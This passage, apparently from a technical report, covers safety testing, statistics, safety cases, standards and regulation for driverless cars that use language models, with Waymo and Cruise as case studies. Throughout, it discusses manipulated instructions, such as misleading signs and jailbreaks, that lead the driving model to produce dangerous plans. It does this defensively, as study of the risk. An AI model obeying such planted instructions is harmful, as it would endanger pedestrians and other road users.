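In a second stage, ScenGE makes the scene harder by adding ten background vehicles and adjusting the paths of the four that most influence the encounter. The adjustments bring these vehicles closer to the test car, keep their motion smooth and move them into its line of sight. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked truck while another vehicle blocks the view.

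Liu and colleagues generated 800 scenes with ScenGE and used them to test three driving models trained by reinforcement learning. The models collided in 82.0% of the scenes on average, compared with 40.1% to 75.1% for scenes from five earlier generators, so ScenGE is good at finding failures. The 82.0% rate does not estimate how often these models would crash on a road, because ScenGE is designed to produce scenes that lead to collisions.

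To estimate a collision rate, testers have to weight each scene by how often it occurs. If a person runs out from behind a van once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits them in 2% of simulated variations, this situation contributes 0.2 collisions per million miles. The frequency of the scene has to come from road data, and it is often less certain than the simulated collision percentage.

Some generated collisions are also unavoidable by the time the person appears. Testers should keep these cases, because the car may have approached too fast. They should rerun the scene at a lower speed and record whether slowing down earlier would have prevented the impact. ScenGE is also limited because its background vehicles follow fixed scripts and, unlike real drivers, don't react to the test car.

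### Checking the simulator and the automated judges

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test in it and on a track. Engineers should record the simulator's prediction before the track run so that they can't adjust it afterwards. If the simulated car stops 2 metres short of the dummy and the real one stops 0.8 metres short, the simulator overestimates the gap by 1.2 metres. At 40 km/h, a delay of about 0.1 seconds that the simulator leaves out would explain that error. Comparing the detection distance, the delay and the braking separately shows which part of the simulation is wrong.

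Real collisions provide another check. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who came out between two queued vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before the impact, and that the child had minor injuries. According to Waymo, as reported in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) at contact.

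Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The Robot Report called this hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. The claim also depends heavily on the human's assumed reaction time. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, braking 0.3 seconds earlier accounts for the whole difference between 14 and 6 mph, so a small change in that assumption could remove much of Waymo's advantage. A reconstruction should report its result for a range of reaction times.

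Large test programmes produce too many runs for people to watch, so developers may use a language model to assess them. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *From Words to Collisions*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro descriptions of 100 simulated drives that ended in a collision and 100 that did not. When the descriptions used map coordinates, the model detected only 12% of the collisions. When the descriptions used positions relative to the car, it detected 96%, but it also reported collisions in 20% of the drives without one.

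Even with the better format, the judge would raise many false alarms at scale. The full set had about 1,000 collisions and 4,700 successful drives. If its error rates held across that set, the judge would correctly flag about 960 collisions and wrongly flag about 940 safe drives. Ordinary code can detect a simulated collision exactly by checking whether two shapes overlap, so there is no reason to use a language model for that.

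Written reports are harder to judge with simple code, and their wording can mislead a model. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify crash reports filed by operators of automated cars. According to the contact points in the structured data, the automated car struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only seven. Jang found that the model tended to follow the operator's framing, despite instructions to use only the geometry of the impact. People should check a sample of any automated judge's verdicts, including verdicts that a run was safe.

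### What small samples can prove

The Dolphins driving model produced dangerous plans in all five trials of one jailbreak. If its true success rate were p, the chance of five successes in a row would be p⁵. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.55

With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore above about 55%. Five trials are enough to show that the attack often works on that model, but not that it always does.

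The same formula gives the number of successful runs a team needs on a test track. To show with 95% confidence that the filter stops the car in more than 95% of cases, the team needs 59 runs without a failure. To show with the same confidence that it does so in more than 99% of cases, the team needs 299. Either result applies only to the kind of scene the team tested.

To compare results, testers need a range for each one. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for two experiments from earlier sections, one on GuardAD and one on the five-rule filter. The method used to calculate these intervals captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

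| Experiment | Collisions | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM alone | 13 of 20 | 65% | 41% to 85% |
| DriveLM with GuardAD | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
| Driving model without the filter | about 19 of 300 | 6.3% | 4% to 10% |
| Driving model with the filter | about 9 of 300 | 3.0% | 1% to 6% |

If GuardAD had no effect, a difference at least as large as 13 collisions against 8 would still occur by chance about one time in five. Both versions received the same recordings, so comparing them case by case would be more informative. Even in the most favourable case, where GuardAD prevented five collisions and caused none, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the collision rate from 65% to 40% would require about 60 separate trials for each version.

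The filter's result is stronger. If the filter had no real effect, a gap as large as 19 against 9 would occur about 8% of the time, which is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold. The 300 runs also covered only 100 routes, and runs on the same route tend to be similar, so they provide less information than runs on 300 different routes would. Adding new routes would give developers firmer evidence than repeating the old ones.

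### How many miles without a death

Drivers in the United States kill pedestrians so rarely per mile that road testing can hardly measure the rate. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, project 6,732 pedestrian deaths in 2025 over 3,311 billion vehicle miles, or 2.03 per billion miles. They estimate a 7% fall from 2024, close to the 8% in *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

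If a fleet has the same death rate r as human drivers, its chance of driving m miles without killing a pedestrian is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than theirs, it has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

m = 3.0 / r = 3.0 / (2.03 per billion miles) ≈ 1.5 billion miles

A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need almost 300 years to drive the required distance of nearly 1.5 billion miles, assuming no pedestrian deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 2.3 billion miles. A major software update could also make the earlier miles less relevant to estimating the updated system's risk.

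Waymo, which has the largest driverless record, had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would kill an average of about 0.55 pedestrians over that distance, with a 58% chance of killing none. A record of no pedestrian deaths at this mileage would therefore be little evidence that a system kills fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

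The national rate is also a crude benchmark because it combines empty rural roads with crowded city streets, and a city taxi meets far more pedestrians per mile than the average car. Jackson and colleagues also point out that no good national figures exist for how far people walk.

Developers should define what they are counting before they start. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count of all pedestrian deaths in crashes involving the fleet would include him, but a count of people the fleet's cars struck first would not. The human benchmark has to use the same definition as the developer's count.

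### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Injuries are common enough to measure sooner. In its 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, regardless of fault. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance in the same places, so Waymo's count is 93% lower. Even with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 84% to 97%, assuming the benchmark of 93 crashes is correct.

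A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers supports the direction of this result. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, which Waymo puts at 92%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that standard, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but the study had too few pedestrian crashes to draw a conclusion about them.

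Only one of those crashes involved a pedestrian. Waymo's rate was 0.24 times the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 1.69, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 97% lower to 69% higher than the human rate.

The choice of benchmark matters even more than the small counts. Waymo's figure of 93 implies 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 0.08 police-reported pedestrian crashes per million. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urban areas and did not adjust for unreported crashes.

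At the lower rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles, so Waymo's seven would still be about 70% fewer. This comparison is rough because the two studies define crashes differently, but it suggests that Waymo's cars do have fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

Empty cars also bias injury figures, because they have no occupants who could be hurt. Jang calculates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause injury. The bias should be much smaller for pedestrian injuries, because the person at risk is outside the car.

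Like Waymo's other crash figures, these results describe its complete system, and they combine five areas and many software versions. They don't apply to another company's car, especially one in which a language model outputs the path directly.

### A worked estimate of the remaining risk

A developer can estimate the remaining risk from manipulated instructions by combining test results for each step between the instruction and a collision. This example uses invented numbers and assumes, as in the earlier analysis of attacks, that a pedestrian is always in the car's path. Each year, 1,000 manipulated instructions reach the language models in a fleet.

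| Link | Probability | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulated instruction reaches the model | | 1,000 |
| The model produces a dangerous plan | 0.3 | 300 |
| The planner accepts the plan and the car can carry it out | 0.2 | 60 |
| The plan check misses it | 0.05 | 3 |
| The safety filter fails to stop the car | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The result is 0.3 collisions a year, or about one every three years. If the collisions occurred independently, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 26%.

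Multiplying the last two probabilities assumes that the guardrails fail independently. Now suppose both take their list of pedestrians from the same detector, so that the filter fails whenever the plan check does. The filter may still fail in only 10% of its own tests, but it no longer removes any of the last three cases. Its probability in this calculation rises from 0.1 to 1:

1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 1 = 3 collisions a year

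The estimate has risen tenfold, and the chance of at least one collision in a year is now 95%. Neither guardrail performs worse than before when tested alone, but the test with both guardrails on would reveal the increase.

Each input also has its own uncertainty. If the 0.05 for the plan check came from five misses in 100 tests, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Even with the other inputs fixed, the first estimate could then range from 0.1 to 0.7 collisions a year. The number of manipulated instructions is usually the weakest input, because nobody can derive it from tests. A developer should publish the result with its range and assumptions, and work first on the link that changes it most.

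### Why ordinary traffic says little about manipulation

A deliberate attack is easier to repeat than an ordinary hazard. If an unusual combination of glare and a dark coat defeats the detector, the same combination is unlikely to occur with the next pedestrian. But someone who finds a sign that misleads the system can put it up again, and every car with the same software may respond in the same way.

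In the first estimate, each manipulated instruction has a 0.0003 probability of causing a collision. If 1,000 different attempts each have that chance, the probability that at least one works is 26%. But an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it, and the 0.0003 probability no longer applies. If that attack works half the time, ten repeats would cause an average of five collisions. An average over many different attempts doesn't show this risk, so testers should also report the worst result for any single attack.

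A fleet's mileage helps estimate how often manipulation succeeds only if it includes attempts at manipulation. If an operator's logs contain ten attempts, all unsuccessful, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), whether the cars drove one million miles or one billion. If the logs contain no attempts, the operator cannot use them to put any limit on the rate.

Even without an attacker, a specific fault can recur while the overall record stays good. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the regulator is examining whether a 2025 software recall worked. According to The Machine Record's entry on the investigation, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents would not appear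 in its injury figures.

Tests for manipulation therefore need people who know the guardrails and keep adapting their attacks to them. The developer should record how many attempts these people make before an attack succeeds, and how often that attack works when repeated. After a fix, the same people should try variations of the attack.

The operator also has to watch for repeated filter interventions at the same place. Two at the same crosswalk on the same day may be a coincidence, but they are reason enough to check the camera images for a sign and to route other cars away until that check is done.

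## Making the safety case and deciding on release

The tests described so far are not enough for a carmaker to decide whether to release a car. Someone also has to connect the results to a claim about the safety of people on the road, look for reasons the connection might fail, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case records this reasoning, and is most useful when it starts from a claim specific enough that a single event could disprove it.

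### One claim and what its words mean

For a driverless taxi with a language model, such a claim could be:

*No instruction reaching the language model can make the car drive into a detectable pedestrian whom it could have avoided.*

A developer could make this claim true by choosing convenient definitions, so the safety case has to define the terms first. "Instruction" should mean any text, speech or image that reaches the model. If it meant only passenger speech, the claim would not cover signs.

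"Detectable" should mean that the filter's own detector is guaranteed to find the person at a stated distance and in stated light and weather. With the illustrative lidar figures used earlier, a child one metre tall is detectable within 30 metres, but a person lying on the road is not detectable at any distance. The safety case should list the people who are not detectable, because the claim gives them no protection.

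"Could have avoided" is the easiest phrase in the definition to abuse. If a car passes a parked van at 50 km/h and someone steps out 10 metres ahead, no brakes could stop the car in time, so a developer might call the collision unavoidable. But at 25 km/h the car would have needed only 7.5 metres to stop. The definition should therefore assume that the car approached at a speed suited to a place where someone may be hidden, whatever its actual speed.

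The safety case needs separate claims for harms that this claim doesn't cover. For example, a manipulated car could brake sharply and cause a rear-end crash, or stop on a crosswalk so that people have to walk around it into traffic.

### The argument and its weakest part

The claim holds if five narrower claims hold.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
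| No instruction can switch off, delay or adjust the safety filter. | Inspection of the wiring and software, and attempts by outside specialists to change the filter from the model's computer | An update or a maintenance tool may open a path that the inspection missed. | One message from the model's side that changes the filter |
| The filter finds every detectable person without the model's help. | Detection tests by distance, height, clothing and light, with the model's computer unplugged | Dirt or glare may blind the filter and the model together. | One detectable person whom the filter misses |
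| The car approaches slowly enough to stop. | Track tests beside parked vans, on dry and wet roads, with adult and child dummies | The car may overestimate the road's grip. | A dummy that the car hits even though the filter braked on time |
| The filter overrides any command that would hit the person. | A proof of the braking rule, and runs in which engineers replace the model's output with full throttle, sharp steering or reverse | The software may differ from the rule in the proof, for instance by ignoring a delay. | One dangerous command that reaches the wheels |
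| After any contact, the car stays still until a human confirms that nobody is under or against it. | Track tests with a dummy in front of, beside and under the car | The car may not notice the contact, or may misjudge where it happened. | Any movement before that confirmation |

Nothing in the table depends on the model refusing a dangerous request. The safety case should hold even if refusals, input checks and plan checks all fail. They are still worth having, because they reduce how often the filter has to act and catch some harms that the filter can't measure.

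Testing cannot prove a claim about every possible instruction. The developer can instead prove that an instruction's wording does not affect the filter, because the filter never receives it. An inspector can confirm this from the list of the filter's inputs. A tester can then play the same sensor recording to the filter twice, giving the model opposite instructions, and check that the filter sets identical limits on throttle, brake and steering.

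An instruction can still change where the car is when a person appears. A sign might divert it into a street full of parked vans, or a passenger might ask it to back out of a driveway. The claims about detection and approach speed must therefore hold on every street the car may use and in every direction it can move. A filter with sensors only at the front would not detect a person behind the car as it reversed.

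The evidence about detection and braking is statistical. It takes 2,995 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the car stops in more than 99.9% of cases of one kind. The safety case could justifiably claim that no instruction can weaken the filter and that, in the scenes tested, the filter stops the car for detectable people at least that often. The risk estimate should include the remaining failures.

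An assessor with little time should start with the claim that the system detects pedestrians. Engineers can check a braking rule mathematically and check wiring by tracing it, but no list of tests covers every way that people on a street vary. The assessor should also be wary of a safety case that lists no open doubts, because its writers may not have looked for any.

Someone outside the development team has to review the safety case. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned the US road safety regulator that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough.

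### What the standards contribute

Five standards help with different parts of the argument, and a language model strains each of them in a different place.

ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software and defines the integrity levels used in the crosswalk analysis. Its methods assume that engineers can write down what each piece of software should do, trace each requirement to the code and test that code. No parameter in a language model corresponds to a requirement such as "yield to pedestrians", so the filter has to meet the strictest requirement.

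ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's limitations. Developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that make a limitation dangerous, and try to reduce the number they haven't yet found. They can work through sun angles, rain and dirt for a camera, but any sentence could be a triggering condition for a language model, and a small change in wording may matter, so they can't come close to listing every condition. A badly worded roadworks sign falls under this standard and an identical sign put up by a prankster falls under ISO/SAE 21434, so the safety case should handle the two together.

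ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two safety standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Much of it covers what a training set has to contain, how to check it, and how a gap in it could lead to a hazard. Carmakers can follow this advice when they train their own pedestrian detectors, but often can't when they adapt a general-purpose language model, because they have never seen most of its training data. They then have to rely on testing what the model does, and must repeat those tests for each version.

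ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack partly by its feasibility, which depends on the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A printed sign requires very little of any of these, so its feasibility rating should be high. The rating for a more difficult attack can go out of date as soon as someone publishes the wording, because others can then copy it without any skill.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, lists what a case has to address but doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. It calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case is starting to fail. Each new version of a language model may invalidate part of the evidence, so the indicators have to show this within days. Developers can also use a language model to write a fluent safety case with little evidence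 behind it, so an assessor should trace at least some claims back to the raw test data.

The newer ISO/TS 5083 covers design, testing and operation together for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and outlines cybersecurity considerations. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, the document exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published. An assessor should therefore ask whether the carmaker applied it or used the exemption.

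### The law in December 2026

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The law is changing quickly, and none of the rules in the table appears to set requirements specifically for language models.

| Rules | Status | Safety case | Manipulated inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Approved in June 2026 but not yet in force | Required | Cybersecurity duties apply, but their reach over signs and speech is unclear | Not named in official summaries; the draft had a statement on AI |
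| UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity | In force | Not required; the maker needs a cybersecurity management system | Attacks on the vehicle's electronics and data | Not named |
| United States, federal | No rule specific to automated driving safety | Not required | No specific rule, though the regulator can act on a safety defect | None known |
| European Union | Own approval rule in force | Required in substance, as documents showing freedom from unreasonable risk | Through UN Regulation 155 | None known |
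| United Kingdom | Act passed in 2024; safety principles still in draft | Expected, through UN Regulation 185 | Left to separate cybersecurity rules | Not in the draft principles |
| China | National standard awaiting approval in June 2026 | Likely, since the standard builds on the UN text | A separate cybersecurity standard, GB 44495 | None announced |

The UN rules on automated driving cover only Level 3 and above, and they exist in two versions. Regulation 185 will be binding in places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China, Canada and others can choose to adopt, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) explains.

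Regulation 185 cannot take effect until the end of January 2027, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) was wrong about this regulation when it reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. Blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of the parties, which is at least 13 of the 62 counted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The same article reports that the June vote was unanimous.

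NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a valid safety case among its requirements. According to UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a vehicle rulemaking database, the two texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use than on pass/fail tests. This approach suits language models because no fixed list of tests could cover their failures, but it also means a careless reviewer could approve a weak argument.

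The safety case for the crosswalk should be stricter than the draft UN requirement, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Read alone, that requirement could excuse a car that had time to stop but hit someone who stepped out against a red light.

The University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) describes the UN regulation as technology neutral, so the regulation would treat a language model like any other driving software. However, the draft contained a statement on artificial intelligence, which carmakers' and suppliers' associations tried to clarify in December 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

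Manipulated inputs are the biggest gap. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is in force and requires makers to manage cybersecurity risks, but a misleading sign can manipulate a driving system without anyone breaking into it. Draft guidance on reporting cyber incidents under the new ADS regulation may widen the gap. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require reports of any threat to a safety-relevant control unit, but would delete a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel, which is the entry that best fits a manipulated instruction. UN delegates could adopt the guidance in March 2027, so there is still time to restore the entry.

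A European Union rule, last consolidated in March 2026, requires carmakers to document that a fully automated vehicle poses no unreasonable safety risk to its occupants or other road users. Carmakers must also have a safety management system and report data from cars in use. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to vehicles mostly indirectly, through future changes to vehicle law.

None of this applies to a Level 2 car with a language model. The UN rule for such systems, as published by the European Union, recognizes that they may not fully comply with traffic rules and relies on the driver to compensate. At the crosswalk in the running example, the driver would have less than half a second to do so. A carmaker should build the same filter for a supervised car, even though the law requires less.

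American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in mainly after a problem appears. Sidley found no federal rule for automated driving as of March 2026 and thought it almost certain that the United States would not copy the UN text into its regulations. But the regulator is moving in a similar direction. In October, it gave the UN group an outline whose potential chapters include safety cases, post-crash behaviour and remote assistance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). States can also set their own conditions, and California's permit decisions determined what happened to Cruise.

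The United Kingdom's approach comes closest to addressing how a car should handle instructions. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes ten safety principles, with a careful and competent human driver as the standard. One principle requires the car to respond safely to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials, and another requires it to obey temporary signs. A car that ignored all instructions would meet neither principle, so it needs a way to tell a police officer from an impostor. Until a reliable way exists, an apparent officer should be able to stop or divert the car but never to send it through an occupied crosswalk.

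Another British principle is that the car should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. A fleet that prevented many crashes between cars but hit more pedestrians would fail it. The department decided against a numerical target, partly because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one.

*Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that China had finished drafting a mandatory standard by June and was putting it through approval. The standard will include standardised test scenarios. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) adds that it will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 than the UN text does. Fixed scenarios make cars easier to compare, but developers can tune a car to pass them, so the scenarios should supplement the safety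 case, not replace it.

### Conditions for release

Meeting the law is a minimum. For the driverless taxi, a release board could require all of the following, with the numbers set before testing starts:

1. The evidence for all five sub-claims comes from the exact hardware and software that will go on the road.
2. For each kind of scene on the test list, the car completes 2,995 simulated runs and 59 track runs in a row without hitting a detectable pedestrian.
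3. With every guardrail on, the most effective attack that testers have found causes no collision in 299 repeats.
4. The car reaches a minimal risk condition with the model's computer switched off, on every type of road in its area.
5. The upper end of the range for the remaining risk is below the company's limit.
6. An independent assessor has no unresolved doubt that could lead to a pedestrian collision.
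7. The operator has rehearsed withdrawing the model from the whole fleet.

A car that fails 5% of track runs has only about a 5% chance of completing 59 in a row. But if the team starts again after each failure without fixing anything, the chance of at least one clean series in ten attempts is about 39%. The team should find and fix the cause of every failure, and report each abandoned series to the assessor.

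The first release should cover fewer driving conditions than the evidence supports. An operator could begin on streets with a limit of 30 km/h and few parked vehicles, then add faster or more crowded streets one at a time. The person who decides on release should be able to say no without losing a bonus that depends on the launch date.

### Changes that require a new approval

An approval covers the car that the assessor examined. Similarly, GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records UN experts' view that a new version of approved AI-based software needs approval again. Under that principle, a model could not keep learning by itself in customers' cars.

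| Change | What may no longer be true | What to do before the fleet carries on as before |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often the model proposes dangerous plans, and how well the input and plan checks catch them | Repeat the attack tests and the runs with guardrails on and off. Confirm that the filter did not change. |
| New input channel | The limits on what each source of text can make the car do | Redo the hazard analysis for that channel, then test it with malicious, mistaken and garbled input. |
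| Changed filter threshold | The braking proof and every stopping test | Treat the car as a new release, even if the change is one number. |
| Newly published attack | The belief that testers had already found the strongest attack | Reproduce it in simulation within days. Restrict the fleet if it gets past the plan check. |

Developers are most likely to underestimate the effect of changing a threshold. Suppose a team responds to complaints about harsh braking by making the filter wait for one more detection before it acts. If the detector runs ten times a second, the filter acts 0.1 seconds later, and at 40 km/h the car travels 1.1 metres further before it brakes. The time needed rises from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. The car in the running example has only 0.48 seconds on a dry road, so the change would cause a collision that the car would otherwise have avoided by stopping.

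A published attack weakens the evidence that the car is safe, even though the car itself hasn't changed. The operator should test the attack before a misleading sign appears on its own streets. If the filter stops the car every time in these tests, the fleet can keep running while engineers repair the earlier checks. If the filter fails even once, the operator should withdraw the model that day.

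Small updates still need some review, or developers will find ways to classify every change as small. A practical rule is to let a change skip full approval only if an independent engineer confirms in writing that it can't affect any of the five sub-claims.

### Running the fleet

The operator needs records to know whether the safety case is still valid. According to Sidley, the UN text requires a tamper-protected store of safety-related events in a standard format. This store, or a separate one, should also keep the same kind of log of instructions and commands that engineers used in testing. The model should be unable to edit or delete entries. Passengers' speech is private, so the operator could delete transcripts after a few weeks unless the filter intervened or a collision followed.

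Filter interventions give an earlier warning than collisions. Suppose the filter normally overrides the model for a pedestrian twice in 10,000 miles. If it does so six times in the first 10,000 miles after an update, a count that high would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if the underlying rate hadn't changed. The operator can pause the update after a day or two, long before anyone could measure a change in injuries. A sudden fall in interventions also needs an explanation, since the model may have improved or the filter may have stopped detecting people.

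When a warning appears, the operator can respond in steps. Routing cars away from one crosswalk disrupts the service very little. Lowering the maximum speed from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 23 metres to about 10, which helps with almost any fault in the software. If the problem is with detection, the operator can restrict driving at night or in rain.

Withdrawing the model is harder, and how much harder depends on the design. If the model only advises a conventional planner, the car may be able to finish its trip without the advice, perhaps with more calls to remote staff. If the model chooses the manoeuvres, the developer needs a simpler decision layer ready to replace it. If the model outputs the car's path directly, the operator has to take the cars off the road. The operator should also protect the withdrawal command, because an attacker who could send it might stop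 hundreds of cars at once and block ambulances.

If the manufacturer of a privately owned car closes, it can no longer carry out its safety duties, a problem that a taxi fleet doesn't have. Germany asked the UN group in May 2026 what happens then (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). People would go on publishing attacks, and nobody would test the car against them. One answer is to have the language model's permission to drive expire unless the manufacturer renews it. If it expired, the owner would drive the car.

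Reporting rules leave out some events that a safety team needs to know about. In the United States, makers report certain crashes to NHTSA, which is seeking to continue this reporting in a streamlined form for three more years. If a sign misled the model but the filter stopped the car, the event would not appear in crash reports. Operators should share such events with each other and with regulators, because the same sign may get past a weaker filter in another company's car.

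Consumer Reports asks for crash reports to state whether the car was outside its permitted conditions, whether a system failed, whether the car tried to reach a minimal risk condition and whether remote staff were involved. It also asks for the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. For a car with a language model, a report should also include the model version, the last instruction and its source, and whether the filter intervened.

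### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A self-driving car can injure a pedestrian further after the first impact, as one did in a crash that involved no language model. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to roughly 7 mph (11 km/h) before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

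The car moved because its software had misclassified the crash as an impact from the side, according to a technical review that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The car then carried out its planned minimal risk manoeuvre by pulling out of traffic, which is a sensible response to many minor collisions. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

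A filter that only monitors the road ahead would not have helped, because the woman was already under the car. The fifth sub-claim covers this situation. In a car with a language model, it must also hold when a passenger shouts "pull over" after a bump or the model advises clearing the lane, and neither should be able to release the brakes.

Both the crash and Cruise's account of it damaged the company. Staff met regulators the next day and played a video, but did not point out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, and that connection problems had interrupted it at some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless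 permits, citing both the danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later.

Cruise's early crash reports to the federal regulator also left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In November, it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition. The collision was therefore not the only cause, but Cruise had never resumed driverless rides.

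Before releasing a car, an operator should give one named person outside the communications team the authority to send regulators the complete recording of a crash within a day. A written summary should accompany the recording and begin with the worst fact. In Cruise's case, the summary would have begun by saying that the car had stopped, then moved again with a woman underneath it.
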